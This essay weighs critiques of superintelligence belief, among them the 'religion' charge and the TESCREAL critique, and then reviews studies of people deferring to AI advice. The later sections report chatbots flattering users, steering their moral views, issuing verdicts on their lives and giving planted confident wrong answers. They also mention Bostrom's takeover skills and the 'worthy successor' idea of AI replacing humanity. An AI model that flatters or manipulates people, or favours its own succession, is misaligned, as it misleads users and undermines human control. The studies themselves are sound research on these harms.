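Cegłowski's central charge is that the belief is "a form of religion". Atheists who could never believe in God can imagine building one. It would be all-powerful and all-knowing, and either benevolent or a devil. There is a sense of urgency, and of course the believers need money. He counted four separate ways in which a superintelligence might make people immortal:

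- It could keep their bodies young with medical nanotechnology.
- It could scan their brains, even frozen ones, and run them on a computer.
- It could reconstruct the dead from other people's memories and from recordings.
- If we already live in a simulation, it could persuade whoever runs it to restore a backup.

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from, or why people like it, is the genetic fallacy. A person may believe in heaven because she is afraid of dying, but her fear doesn't affect whether heaven exists. Gray observed that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that you have to look at the arguments and the results to tell them apart. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* similarly sets aside Yudkowsky's personality and the politics of the AI industry, because neither settles whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

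The resemblance to religion is still evidence against a belief about the future if false beliefs of this kind take a religious form more often than true ones do. Suppose someone thinks the probability of extinction from superintelligence is 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and that a false warning is twice as likely as a true one to look religious. Her odds fall to 1 to 18, or about 5 per cent, but it would be strange to ignore a 5 per cent chance of extinction. She should also make this adjustment only once, because the godlike machine, the urgency and the appeals for money all follow from the claim that something very powerful is coming soon, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence.

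Gray went further, arguing that once you have heard someone's reasons, it matters little whether the person looks like a crank. That is right for a reader who can judge the reasons, but it doesn't help the young man under the streetlight, who finds every argument convincing. Cegłowski's outside view is most useful to people like that young man, and least useful to experts who can check the premises themselves.

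The religious form of the belief in superintelligence may be better evidence of how it spread than of whether it is true. Cegłowski thought the arguments appealed to religious instincts, which made them hard to uproot. This might explain why some people change their lives after hearing a technical argument, though he did not compare them with people who heard it and did not. Believers sometimes invite challenges to the doctrine. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, Shapira (2026) defended three claims: that godlike AI is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal outcome. Attendees challenged him on each in turn, and the audience voted on when to bring in the next opponent. Few cult leaders invite such debates, though theologians also hold them.

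The other outside arguments concern behaviour. The genetic fallacy is not a good reply to them, because a true belief can still make people behave badly. Cegłowski said the technology industry was full of rich men who thought they were Batman, and that nobody wanted to be Robin. He accused the industry's leaders of "AI cosplay", behaving as they imagined a superintelligence would. Bostrom had listed six skills an AI would need to take over the world, including strategy, social manipulation and hacking, and Cegłowski thought that believers in Silicon Valley were using the list themselves. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator.

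Gray doubted that people who worried about AI were any more manipulative than other programmers, though neither he nor Cegłowski had data. In any case, he added, nobody would set the budget for nuclear security by how much they liked the physicist Leo Szilard. Later events supported Cegłowski's prediction that the public would eventually turn against an elite that kept exercising power, since the anger over data centres in 2026 was partly anger at such an elite.

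Cegłowski ended with the harms he thought fear of an apocalypse was obscuring, including surveillance, biased or careless automated decisions, and the power that AI gives its owners. He compared this to the atomic bomb's designers worrying so much about igniting the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. Gray replied that attention to one danger of AI would probably draw attention to the others. Neither man offered evidence of how concern about one danger affects public attention to the others, though researchers can measure this.

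### Still in circulation

Boing Boing (2016) recommended the talk that December as an explanation of how an idea without evidence had persuaded so many brilliant people. Almost ten years later, the site introduced it to new readers in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), which repeated the cat example and the phrase "nerd Apocalypse". Geoff Shullenberger presented the religious reading in a *Washington Post* essay in August 2026.

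Cegłowski mostly took the believers to be sincere and thought a crazy idea was distracting them. Some recent critics make a different accusation, about power. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep it safe. This accusation could be fair even if the machines turn out to be as dangerous as the prophets say.

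Robbins (2026) stays closer to the original argument in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, complaining that elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have bigger problems. He compares these elites to the court of Æthelred the Unready, the English king who responded to a Viking army in 1009 with three days of fasting, barefoot processions and prayer. A few years later, an archbishop wrongly announced that the world was nearing its end. The Viking threat was real, however, and the army burned Oxford after the prayers.

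## The TESCREAL critique

Cegłowski treated the fear of superintelligence as a single idea that had captured many clever people. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace that fear to seven overlapping ideologies, which they also blame for the attempt to build superintelligence. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and says Google fired her over concerns she raised about large language models. Torres once belonged to some of the movements the two now criticize.

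They introduced the acronym TESCREAL, pronounced "tess-cree-all", in 2023 and published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public discussion, Torres explains that the acronym began as a way to save space. Whenever their draft mentioned someone like Nick Bostrom, they had to list all the movements he was connected with. The letters stand for:

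- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to transcend human limits.
- **Extropianism:** intelligence and order can grow without limit, preferably through free markets.
- **Singularitarianism:** greater-than-human intelligence is coming, and people should help to create it.
- **Cosmism:** humans will merge with machines, spread through space and eventually re-engineer the universe.
- **Rationalism:** people can train themselves to reason better, as the LessWrong community tries to do.
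- **Effective altruism:** people should work out how to do the most good, and do it.
- **Longtermism:** the far future is a key moral concern.

Cosmism is the least familiar of the TESCREAL ideologies. In the paper, the term refers to the modern version set out by Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI. Gebru had never heard of cosmism before she read his work. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan suggests dropping it so that the remaining letters could be rearranged to spell REALEST.

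Gebru and Torres make four main claims:

1. The seven ideologies share people and a history.
2. They descend from eugenics and keep many of its prejudices.
3. AGI is an unsafe goal, because nobody can specify or test it as they would a system with a limited purpose.
4. The ideologies drive the race to build AGI.

### Shared people

Bostrom is their best example. He was an Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped found longtermism. His Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Yudkowsky fits nearly as many of the labels. Torres (2023) reports in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while.

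The overlap is weaker among ordinary members. The transhumanist sociologist James Hughes reported in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (2013) that almost half of survey respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported transhumanism alone, and about a third supported neither. So roughly one transhumanist in three did not support singularitarianism. Only about a quarter of respondents to the 2024 LessWrong survey said outright that they were effective altruists. Someone who holds one of these views is more likely to hold the others, but doesn't necessarily hold any of them.

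### The eugenics claim

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves, according to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), a summary of their paper. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and tried to change the population over generations by encouraging people with desirable traits to have children and preventing the "unfit" from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering offered a way to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres count the TESCREAL ideologies as part of the second wave.

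Some of the evidence for the TESCREAL critique concerns historical links between eugenics, transhumanism and AGI. *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a Globaia website based on the paper, notes that Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru told Truthdig that Goertzel's early book on AGI surprised her because the link to transhumanism was so direct. She said he wanted to create "transhuman AGI", a successor to humanity.

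The rest of the critique concerns attitudes to race and intelligence. In 1996, members of the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Torres found a racist email that Bostrom had written that year, as a 23-year-old student, and described finding it in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023). Bostrom has apologised for the email. His 2002 paper on existential risk lists "dysgenic pressures" as a threat to humanity's future, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children than more intelligent people. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people, called PELTIV, in which a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points.

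An idea's origins don't discredit it. Galton also invented the statistical measure of correlation, and scientists who detest his politics use it every day because it works. Transhumanists add that they want individuals to choose enhancements for themselves, whereas governments forced sterilisation on people. Torres replies that a supposedly liberal eugenics would restrict freedom in practice, but in an interview with Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, accepted that altering embryos to prevent horrific diseases could sometimes be permissible. Torres worries that enhancement requires somebody to decide which people count as better. That is a good reason to examine particular proposals, regardless of Huxley's membership of the Eugenics Society.

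The evidence about attitudes is more damaging, since it concerns how influential people value others. PELTIV is stronger evidence than the old emails, because an organisation designed and tested it. But a collection of offensive remarks can't show how common such views are among thousands of people over thirty years, or whether they are more common than in other highly educated circles.

It is also hard to show that these attitudes cause the harms Gebru describes. Her examples include the Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT, one of whom said that five months of the work had affected him so badly that he lost his family. But clothing companies have long sent unpleasant work to poor countries because labor is cheap there, so the practice does not depend on beliefs about posthuman intelligence.

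### Why a machine for everything is hard to test

Engineers who build a system for one job can say what it is for, where it will operate and how often it may fail. Suppose a program reads one kind of chest scan. If it makes no mistakes on *n* scans chosen at random from those it will meet in use, we can be 95 per cent confident that:

error rate < 3 ÷ *n* (approximately)

If a system read 3,000 randomly sampled scans without a mistake, that would suggest an error rate below one in a thousand. This works only because there is a known population of scans to sample. Nobody can take a random sample of everything people might ask a general machine to do. Gebru and Torres call general systems "unscoped" and conclude that nobody can design adequate tests of what they should be used for.

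AI developers disagree about what AGI is. Globaia lists several of their definitions, including OpenAI's, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argued at a leading machine-learning conference that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to set well-motivated goals, and they recommended more specific ones.

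This is the best argument in the paper, and it doesn't depend on the history. But it has limits, because a hospital can test a general model on its own scans before relying on it. The danger arises mainly when people use the model for something nobody tested. A system with a narrow purpose can also be dangerous, such as a program that only designs deadly viruses.

The argument also brings its authors close to the position of an opponent, Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the AGI race would leave our species disempowered and eliminated.

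### One religion with two sects

Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian and, after leaving the faith, found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". Torres's second published paper had criticised transhumanism, but Torres then decided that the technologies were inevitable and that it was better to join the transhumanists and steer the project. For years Torres wrote about existential risk alongside well-known members of the movement.

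Torres gave Gebru three reasons for leaving the movement. Reading scholars who weren't white men had made its vision of the future look impoverished, and the philosophical arguments for longtermism had turned out to be weaker than Torres expected. Torres also said the history of violent utopian movements suggested that people who expect paradise, and believe the end justifies the means, may not rule anything out. Torres now identifies as an "ardent apostate". Scholars of new religions have long disagreed about how far to trust former members, who know a group from the inside but have also rejected it.

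Torres calls TESCREALism a "secular religion" and regards the people who fear AI and those who want it faster as rival sects within it. Both hope for immortality, space colonies and minds far beyond ours, and in Torres's account they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Effective accelerationism came too late to be included in the acronym, but Torres counts it as part of the bundle, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's view that effective accelerationism and effective altruism have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

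Brennan accepts part of this. Just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech, Brennan thinks outsiders can see assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share. Both think that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligence descended from ours should spread to the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a debate as though everyone in it held all of them. An effective altruist, for example, may fear AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

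Brennan also objects that the bundle hides the most important disagreement. Yudkowsky thinks AI will kill everyone unless research stops, while Andreessen thinks that stopping it will kill people whom AI could have saved. Even if the two want the same future for humanity, the people whose lives are at stake have more reason to care about this disagreement. Torres's grouping is useful for asking who decided that humanity should colonise the galaxy, but it is little help in deciding whether to build superintelligent AI.

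The two also mean different things by extinction. For Torres, humanity goes extinct if posthumans replace us. Brennan thinks an upload with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences could still be Brennan, and calls Yudkowsky one of the most "anti-death people" they have ever met. Torres and Brennan disagree about what makes someone the same person, a philosophical question that neither side can settle by calling the other a religion.

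Torres fears that longtermists will neglect people alive today, and climate change in particular. Brennan replies that the longtermist philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand. Anyone who accepts that figure and values the distant future has more reason than other people to cut emissions. Longtermists give AI priority because they think it is even more dangerous, and Torres needs evidence about AI to answer that claim.

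Brennan is less fair in concluding that Torres's critique comes from a complete rejection of technological progress. Torres has called for slowing or halting innovation, and Brennan reasonably asks what would happen to premature babies who need ventilators. But Torres told Sirius that they favour good technology, including advanced devices to help people who can't walk, without the large corporations that usually control it. Even if Torres's own utopia were unworkable, that wouldn't make longtermism more convincing.

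### Defences from the left

James Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh answered Gebru and Torres in the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". In November 2025 they were still defending transhumanism in *Are we living in fast times?*, an episode of the podcast Bungacast. "Conspiracy theories" goes too far, since most of the links that Gebru and Torres describe come from published books, public conferences and known donations. "Left futurism" suggests a better objection, because Hughes is a democratic socialist and many other transhumanists are liberals.

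Torres readily agreed with Sirius, who once edited a transhumanist magazine, that transhumanists vary. But Torres said that Hughes had little influence compared with Bostrom, and that "TESCREALism" was meant to capture a techno-utopian vision and point to its worst aspects. That weakens the claim that bad attitudes run through the whole bundle, because anyone who uses a label to pick out the worst aspects of seven movements will naturally find some in each. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper about competing ideas of AGI, similarly warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

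Torres also replies that longtermists avoid stating their real goals in public because they know how strange those goals sound. In October 2025 Torres argued in Truthdig that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares were hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind concern about AI safety. But Yudkowsky has been publishing his transhumanist views since 1996. The accusation also makes the theory hard to test, because people who conceal these goals will say the same thing as people who don't hold them.

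### The critique reaches policymakers

Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, brought the argument to a policy audience in *The Myth of AGI*. Hanna recommends the TESCREAL paper and advises readers who hear about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social problems the speaker wants to paper over.

In September 2026 Maréchal went further in an essay about the "cult of AI". She writes that until 2025 she thought these beliefs too absurd to be worth debating, but changed her mind because the believers had gained power. Her main example is SpaceX, whose June share sale briefly made Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire. Much of the company's pitch to investors depended on the claim that the AI industry would soon create AGI or superintelligence. Some of her colleagues dislike the acronym, so she offers other names, such as the writer Douglas Rushkoff's "The Mindset". She thinks the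 ideology's ultimate aim is to automate away human labour and replace democracy with rule by the rich.

The share sale is good evidence that companies can make money from the belief, but it doesn't show that believers share a plan to end democracy. Maréchal also attributes the view that AI is the most transformative technology of all time to the cult, though people could reach that view by watching what AI does. In *Silicon Valley Has a God Problem*, a polemic built on the TESCREAL critique, Drummond (2025) said that language models were arguably less intelligent than a fruit fly. About a year later, AI models wrote the proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in November 2026.

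O'Sullivan focuses more on the effects of superintelligence prophecies than on their origins. He argues that they turn questions about corporate accountability and workers' rights into abstract puzzles about controlling a future machine. In his account, AI companies then become humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that conveniently requires enormous investment, little regulation and concentrated authority. As evidence, he cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which placed its strongest duties on developers of the largest models, and a British taskforce on extreme risks that later became part of the AI Security Institute. Meanwhile, he writes, warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm controls must rely on increasingly inadequate laws.

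O'Sullivan's examples show that governments took the prophecies seriously, but they don't fit the rest of his argument well. If the prophecies were meant to avoid regulation, it is odd that they led to special duties for the largest developers. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. The donors behind Leading the Future have since spent millions of dollars fighting state safety laws that arose partly from the same fears. Warnings about superintelligence can make a company look important, but they can also lead to rules that its owners oppose.

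### Belief and profit

Maréchal's argument depends on the paper's claim that ideology drives the race to AGI, and the history of the companies partly supports that claim. DeepMind's founders attended transhumanist conferences, and one of them, Shane Legg, spoke at the Singularity Summit. Gebru describes a cycle in which each attempt to save humanity from AGI creates another company trying to build it. Google bought DeepMind, so Musk and others founded OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff thought it too careless and left to found Anthropic, which Torres calls "essentially an EA company". In 2023 Musk signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development and soon afterwards announced his own AI company.

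Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is highly polemical and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. He also said that Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them, which discourages scholars from engaging with the idea. Torres answered that the term is fairly new and increasingly common, that what counts as "polemical" is subjective, and that there is good reason to be upset about a movement so dangerous and often racist.

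That reply justifies the tone but doesn't account for the missing history. John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed in 1955 to make machines that could simulate every aspect of intelligence, decades before anyone called themselves an Extropian. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks made today's AI possible, also came from outside the bundle. Torres remembers that it was hard to interest them in superintelligence. Gebru thinks that Bengio became alarmed after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. He may have, but AI was also improving very quickly at the time, and that alone could have changed his mind.

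In the interview with Sirius, Torres said that the race to AGI has two main causes, profit and TESCREALism, and that there are other motives for developing AI in general. Gebru and Torres also acknowledge that many people working on AGI don't hold TESCREAL views. Drummond argues more bluntly that technology companies want to sell chips and data centres, and that their shares are worth much more if investors believe growth will never stop. An executive can profit from promising superintelligence whether or not he believes in it, so public statements are weak evidence of what drives a company.

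The timing of people's decisions is more informative. DeepMind began in 2010, when AGI was barely respectable and there was no product to sell, and OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. Belief explains both better than the prospect of quick profits does. After ChatGPT attracted a huge audience, a company could want a rival product without holding any cosmic vision. Mark Zuckerberg, whom Drummond quotes, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be less risky than being late to the technology that will create the most value. The Chinese company DeepSeek also says it is pursuing AGI, though it has no known part in the history that Gebru and Torres trace.

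Ideology therefore largely explains why the first of these companies were founded and chose AGI as their goal, but most of the money that followed came for commercial reasons. Even if every executive gave up transhumanism, their competitors and shareholders would still give them reasons to continue.

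## The belief that AI knows better than people

Most people who talk to chatbots don't worship them, as some spiralists do, but many think that an AI's answer is likely to be better than their own. That belief can mean three things:

- AI is more accurate than people on some questions.
- People should therefore defer to it, which means adopting its judgement in place of their own because they think it more reliable.
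- AI should decide what is good, and may even deserve to replace us.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. Accountants are right to trust a calculator's long division over their own, but its accuracy at arithmetic is no evidence that it can judge whether tax evasion is wrong.

### Weizenbaum and the argument from respect

Long before modern AI, psychologists had evidence that machines could be more accurate than people. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas nearly always did at least as well.

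Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought deferring to a machine could be wrong even where the machine performed well. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled, and argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers should not do certain tasks even if they can.

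He gave two reasons. The first was that computers were not wise, because they had not lived a human life. The second was that a judge or therapist owes people a respect and understanding that only another person can give. Better machines may weaken the first argument, but not the second.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Joseph Weizenbaum condemned the question as monstrous in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In a review, McCarthy called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and stood by his question, provided that "tell" meant "eventually tell".

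In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka makes the argument from respect more precise. Judges, doctors and citizens already have obligations to the people they make decisions about. Susienka argues that outsourcing a high-stakes decision risks degrading the dignity of both the decision-maker and the person affected, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. The argument is most persuasive when the AI and the expert are equally accurate. If the AI makes half as many mistakes, a patient may care more about surviving than about who read the scan, and a doctor can still explain the result and discuss what to do.

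### Harari on dataism

The historian Yuval Noah Harari described a much more sweeping form of deference in *Homo Deus* (2016). He called it dataism, a word the columnist David Brooks had used in 2013 for a milder faith in measurement. Harari's dataists believe that the universe consists of flows of data and that the value of anything depends on what it contributes to processing them. In his account, people first looked to gods for authority, then under humanism to their own feelings, and may next look to algorithms that know them better than they know themselves.

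One of his examples is the actress Angelina Jolie, who felt healthy in 2013 but had both breasts removed after a genetic test. Her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent. It was sensible to trust the test over her feelings about her health, but she still had to decide what to do about the result. Another woman with the same result might have chosen regular screening because she minded the surgery more.

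Harari isn't a dataist. He ends the book by asking whether life is just data processing, and he worries about what will happen to people once algorithms can work without them. Lanier made a similar complaint about "cybernetic totalism" sixteen years earlier. Few people call themselves dataists, so Harari's account is more useful as a warning about where the habit of deferring to algorithms might lead than as a description of an existing movement.

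### How people respond to a machine's advice

Early experiments seemed to show that people deferred to machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students had done on their course. Participants could stake their payment on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts alongside the true answers were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the person. They seemed to forgive a person's errors more readily than the model's.

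Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate, which gave a measure of how far the advice had moved them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 158, they have moved 8 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.4. In Logg's experiment, participants gave the same advice an average weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after seeing it make mistakes, but Logg's had seen no mistakes, so the two findings are compatible.

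Unlike these older algorithms, chatbots answer almost any question and explain themselves fluently. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot is wrong. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, 359 people attempted seven puzzles. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give confident wrong answers to some of the puzzles.

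People working alone got 46 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with the assistant got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and about 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on only about half the puzzles, but when they did and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80 per cent of the time. People with the assistant were also more confident than those working alone. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

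In another of the experiments, some participants earned money for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were correct. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20 per cent in the control group, but still followed most of the bad advice.

"Surrender" may be too harsh a word for some of this. People probably consult an assistant when they are unsure, and it can be reasonable to follow a source that has usually been reliable. The participants didn't know that the researchers had tampered with the assistant.

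*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer. The researchers deliberately used a model that nearly always got these questions wrong, although stronger models often got most of them right. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions without AI and 6 per cent with it. In a later experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

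Some participants in that later experiment gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. Those with access to AI advice were right 17 per cent of the time and hardly ever said "I don't know", so they lost more than six cents a question on average. They would have done better to say so every time. Showing the advice automatically, as search engines now do, had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

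### When deferring pays

Suppose a woman has 100 questions to answer and an AI system to help her. Eighty are of a familiar kind, on which the system is right 95 per cent of the time and she is right 75 per cent. The other twenty are unlike anything the system learned from, and on those it is right 50 per cent of the time and she is right 70 per cent.

| What she does | Right on the 80 familiar questions | Right on the 20 unfamiliar ones | Total |
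|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Never defers | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| Defers only on familiar questions | 76 | 14 | 90 |

Refusing all help is the worst of these policies, and deferring selectively is the best. But the 90 assumes that she can always tell which kind of question she faces. If she recognises each kind correctly with probability *s*, the number she can expect to get right is:

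right answers = 70 + 20*s*

If she sorts the questions by guessing, *s* is 0.5 and she gets 80 right, which is worse than always deferring. She does better than always deferring only if she sorts more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly. This is an argument for deference, because people who override a good system whenever they feel like it may do worse than people who never override it. But if more than half of the questions are unfamiliar, she would do better to ignore the system altogether than to follow it every time.

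The system also has to be more accurate than the person. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, about 400 people answered general knowledge questions and then saw advice attributed to an AI. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the people receiving it. When it contradicted their answers, they switched 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy went from 62.7 to 63.1 per cent.

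People can learn which chatbots to trust if someone tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five difficult questions with a chatbot that argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. When people received feedback after each conversation, a chatbot with a good record persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and one with a bad record 21 per cent. Without feedback, a chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and one that had always been right 38 per cent. Trust in the chatbots started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. But people most want advice on questions like whom to marry or which career to choose, where feedback comes late or never.

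### Theorems and research proposals

Mathematicians can get unusually good feedback on whether a proof is correct. When AI systems proved in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, they also produced versions of the proof that could be verified by a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from the ones before it. Mathematicians therefore didn't have to defer to the AI systems about whether the theorem was true, although they still had to check that the formal statement meant what they intended.

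Nobody can check in the same way whether a research project is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research:

1. A language model wrote the proposals.
2. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one to the other.
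4. Each AI model then tried to pick the proposal that the researchers had preferred.

On the TASTE test, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, even though AI models can settle famous problems in mathematics.

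The test is small, however. Someone who guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so the results can't reliably rank the models or show that they are getting worse. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter estimated that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

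Other tests suggest that AI's weakness is choosing what to work on. *TasteVal* (2026) found that the best model beat human experts at designing experiments. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI proposals with human papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely they were to succeed.

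When AI presents a weak proposal well, someone deciding whether to defer to it has little sign of the weakness. A person who has watched AI prove theorems may also wrongly treat a request for research advice as the same kind of question.

### Taking moral advice from a chatbot

Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* describes the case for letting AI judge right and wrong. People are biased, the argument goes, whereas an AI can combine more kinds of knowledge and reason consistently without getting tired or upset, so it might weigh people's interests more impartially.

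Many people resist the idea at first. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, quotes a participant who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant advised by a robot described following it blindly. But some of this resistance fades when people read the advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took dilemmas from the New York Times column "The Ethicist" and had GPT-4 answer them too. They divided 642 people into three groups:

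- Among those who saw only the dilemmas, 72.6 per cent of choices were for a human adviser.
- Among those who read both answers and knew who had written each, 53.2 per cent favoured the human expert.
- Among those who read both without knowing the authors, 46.3 per cent did.

The gap between the last two groups is the clearest evidence of prejudice against AI, since only the labels changed. The larger drop is harder to interpret because the first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the others said which answer was more useful. People can find an answer useful and still want a person to talk to.

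*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI recommendations with reasons influenced people's moral judgements about as much as social pressure from other people did, and that recommendations without reasons had less effect. This is reassuring if people are weighing the reasons, but a chatbot can give fluent reasons for almost any position.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from the same model, GPT-4o. They instructed one to argue from moral rules and the other from consequences. After 124 people had each discussed twenty dilemmas with one of the chatbots, their judgements had moved towards its theory, and most of the shift remained two weeks later. The follow-up used the same dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their answers. Even so, the experiment counts against regarding AI as a neutral judge,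 because the same model persuaded people in opposite directions when the researchers gave it different instructions.

Another bias of commercial chatbots is sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the poster did, the models still took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time.

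Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet people trusted sycophantic models more and preferred them. In a related experiment, telling participants that the advice came from a person instead of an AI made no clear difference, but flattery had a stronger effect on those who thought their adviser was objective. People who defer to a sycophantic chatbot may therefore just become more confident in what they already thought.

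*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, describes users who repeatedly asked an AI whether their spending, dating or career choices were acceptable, and who adopted its rules as their own. The AI told them what they "should" and "must" do without asking what they valued.

*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes philosophers who want AI moral advisors to play a more modest role, questioning people's assumptions and helping them reason without issuing verdicts. Users would still make the decision, but Lyu's experiment, in which all participants made their final judgements themselves, suggests that a series of well-chosen questions could also lead people towards a conclusion.

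### The "worthy successor"

A few people think that AI should eventually take over from humanity. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He hosted a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025. Faggella thinks a worthy successor would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and forms of value. He has called for international governance because a careless race might produce a powerful machine with no inner life. He is more cautious than Richard Sutton, who regards succession as inevitable.

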